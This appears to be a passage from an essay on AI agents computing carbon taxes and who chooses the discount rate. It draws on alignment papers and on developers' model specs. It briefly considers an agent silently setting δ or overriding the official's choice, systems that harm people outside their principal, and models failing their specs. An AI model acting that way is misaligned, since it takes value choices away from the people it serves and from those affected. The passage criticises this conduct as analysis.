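In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system that shows users the choices behind an answer. It turns an open question into a tree where the user picks a framing, an assumption or a value at each branch, and different paths lead to different answers. For instance, someone who asks whether we should fear death might first decide whether the question is about what death takes away or how it feels to face it. Users can go back and change a choice, or start from an answer and trace the choices that led to it.

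One AI agent writes the tree, another checks it, and another repairs the parts that fail. Two of the six checks would be especially useful for a policy model. One looks for plausible options missing from the tree. The other tests whether an option commits the user to more than its wording states. An option called "standard economic assumptions" would fail this test if it also set δ to 3 percent. The researchers tuned the checks with an expert in each of three fields: philosophy, poetry and judging how an AI assistant should answer difficult requests. The checks then agreed with the experts on 91 percent of held-out test cases.

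Fifteen students tried the system. The five in the philosophy group discussed a question with ChatGPT and wrote a short essay, then explored the tree for up to 20 minutes and revised it. One reversed their answer, two changed a definition or conclusion, one separated different readings of the question before answering, and one added open questions. Since everyone used the tree second, some of these changes may have come from having more time to think.

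The trees were large, averaging 60 decisions and 140 answers in philosophy and 464 decisions and 632 answers in poetry. One student called the experience "overwhelming", and another worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure", which is the steering objection from a user's point of view. Of the five who judged AI responses, three became more confident in their views and two became less confident, one of whom attributed the change to greater clarity. Learning how much depends on δ might also make an official less confident, which would be awkward but could be the right response.

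Ye, Huang and colleagues didn't test the system on economic policy. Its steps would be easier to check for a carbon tax than for philosophy. A language model writes the answers in their trees, so it is only possible to check whether each step seems reasonable. With DICE, the agent can change δ, rerun the model and show exactly what happens to the tax. Choices that no parameter represents would be harder, because each branch would need a different model.

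### People affected who are not the principal

Most people affected by a carbon tax will never talk to the agent. Korinek and Balwit call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, and socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. They illustrate the difference with two developers. Ted wants a résumé filter without racial bias, but his program fails at direct alignment because it picks up race from names and addresses. Mark's program, which he leaves running, keeps people on a social network as he intended, but it fails at social alignment because it also increases political polarization.

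A carbon tax can fail in the same way Mark's program did. If the official wants the lowest tax she can defend, a directly aligned agent could discount at 7 percent and count only domestic damage, as the first Trump administration did to get a figure of about $1. The agent would serve her well but harm foreigners and people not yet born.

The agent can't avoid choosing δ and η by serving society instead of the official. Korinek and Balwit base their ideal of social alignment on welfare economics and describe it with social welfare functions. Anyone who writes such a function for people living at different times has to choose a δ and an η, even if the δ is zero. If the agent overrode the official and set δ to zero, it would be making the kind of "philosopher-king" judgment that Weitzman accused Stern of making, and voters would have even less control over that judgment.

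Korinek and Balwit accept that nobody can reach the ideal in practice. Society can rank only some outcomes, and they suggest aligning AI systems with this partial ranking. In DICE-2023, for example, a $32 carbon price is better than no price at any constant discount rate from 1 to 5 percent, as long as damage abroad counts. An agent working on the official's $1 tax could tell her this without saying which price is best.

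In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that alignment is a governance problem that engineering alone can't solve. An AI system can perform almost perfectly and be open to inspection, yet still serve one group at the expense of others. LaCroix also observes that in predictive policing, the communities the system affects most have the least access to ways of correcting it.

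People born in 2150 cannot object today, but someone alive now can object on their behalf if the necessary information is public. A government could require its agencies to publish the settings an agent used, so that a newspaper or an opposition party could rerun the model with a different δ. The official would still make the decision but would find it harder to present the result as purely technical.

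### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies have started to write rules for situations like the official's. OpenAI revised its public rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. A request for an optimal carbon tax that doesn't mention δ is one such situation.

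Several of the rules favor returning the choice of δ to people. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants, or what future society should choose". An agent that silently sets δ comes close to doing both. OpenAI also tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has made. This counts against inferring δ from old sea walls without then asking people to choose. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes that a new section covers how the model should use past conversations and other context to understand people's preferences, so the agent could still mention the sea walls as evidence.

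Before this revision, the February 2025 version of the rules already instructed models to state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, as Mowshowitz recorded in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

Other parts of the 2026 Spec are harder to apply to a discount rate. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side if a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. One careful model might treat the market rate as objective because economists can measure it, while another might treat the use of any single rate as taking a side.

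Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. The Spec mentions a user who might regret sending an angry email. Most people can guess what they will think of such an email the next morning, but an official could reflect on δ for years and remain undecided.

In Mowshowitz's comparison, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue more than rules. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to offer balanced information on contested questions. A short table of the carbon tax at each discount rate, with the case for each rate, would do this. But Claude would first have to notice that the rate is contested, which is easy to miss when the task looks like running a program.

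Companies can't assume that their models follow these rules. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin reports. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how they should behave, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. It used the developers' own models as judges, on the premise that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules by the developer's own standard. A judge that didn't identify δ as a value choice could approve a carbon tax report that never mentioned it.
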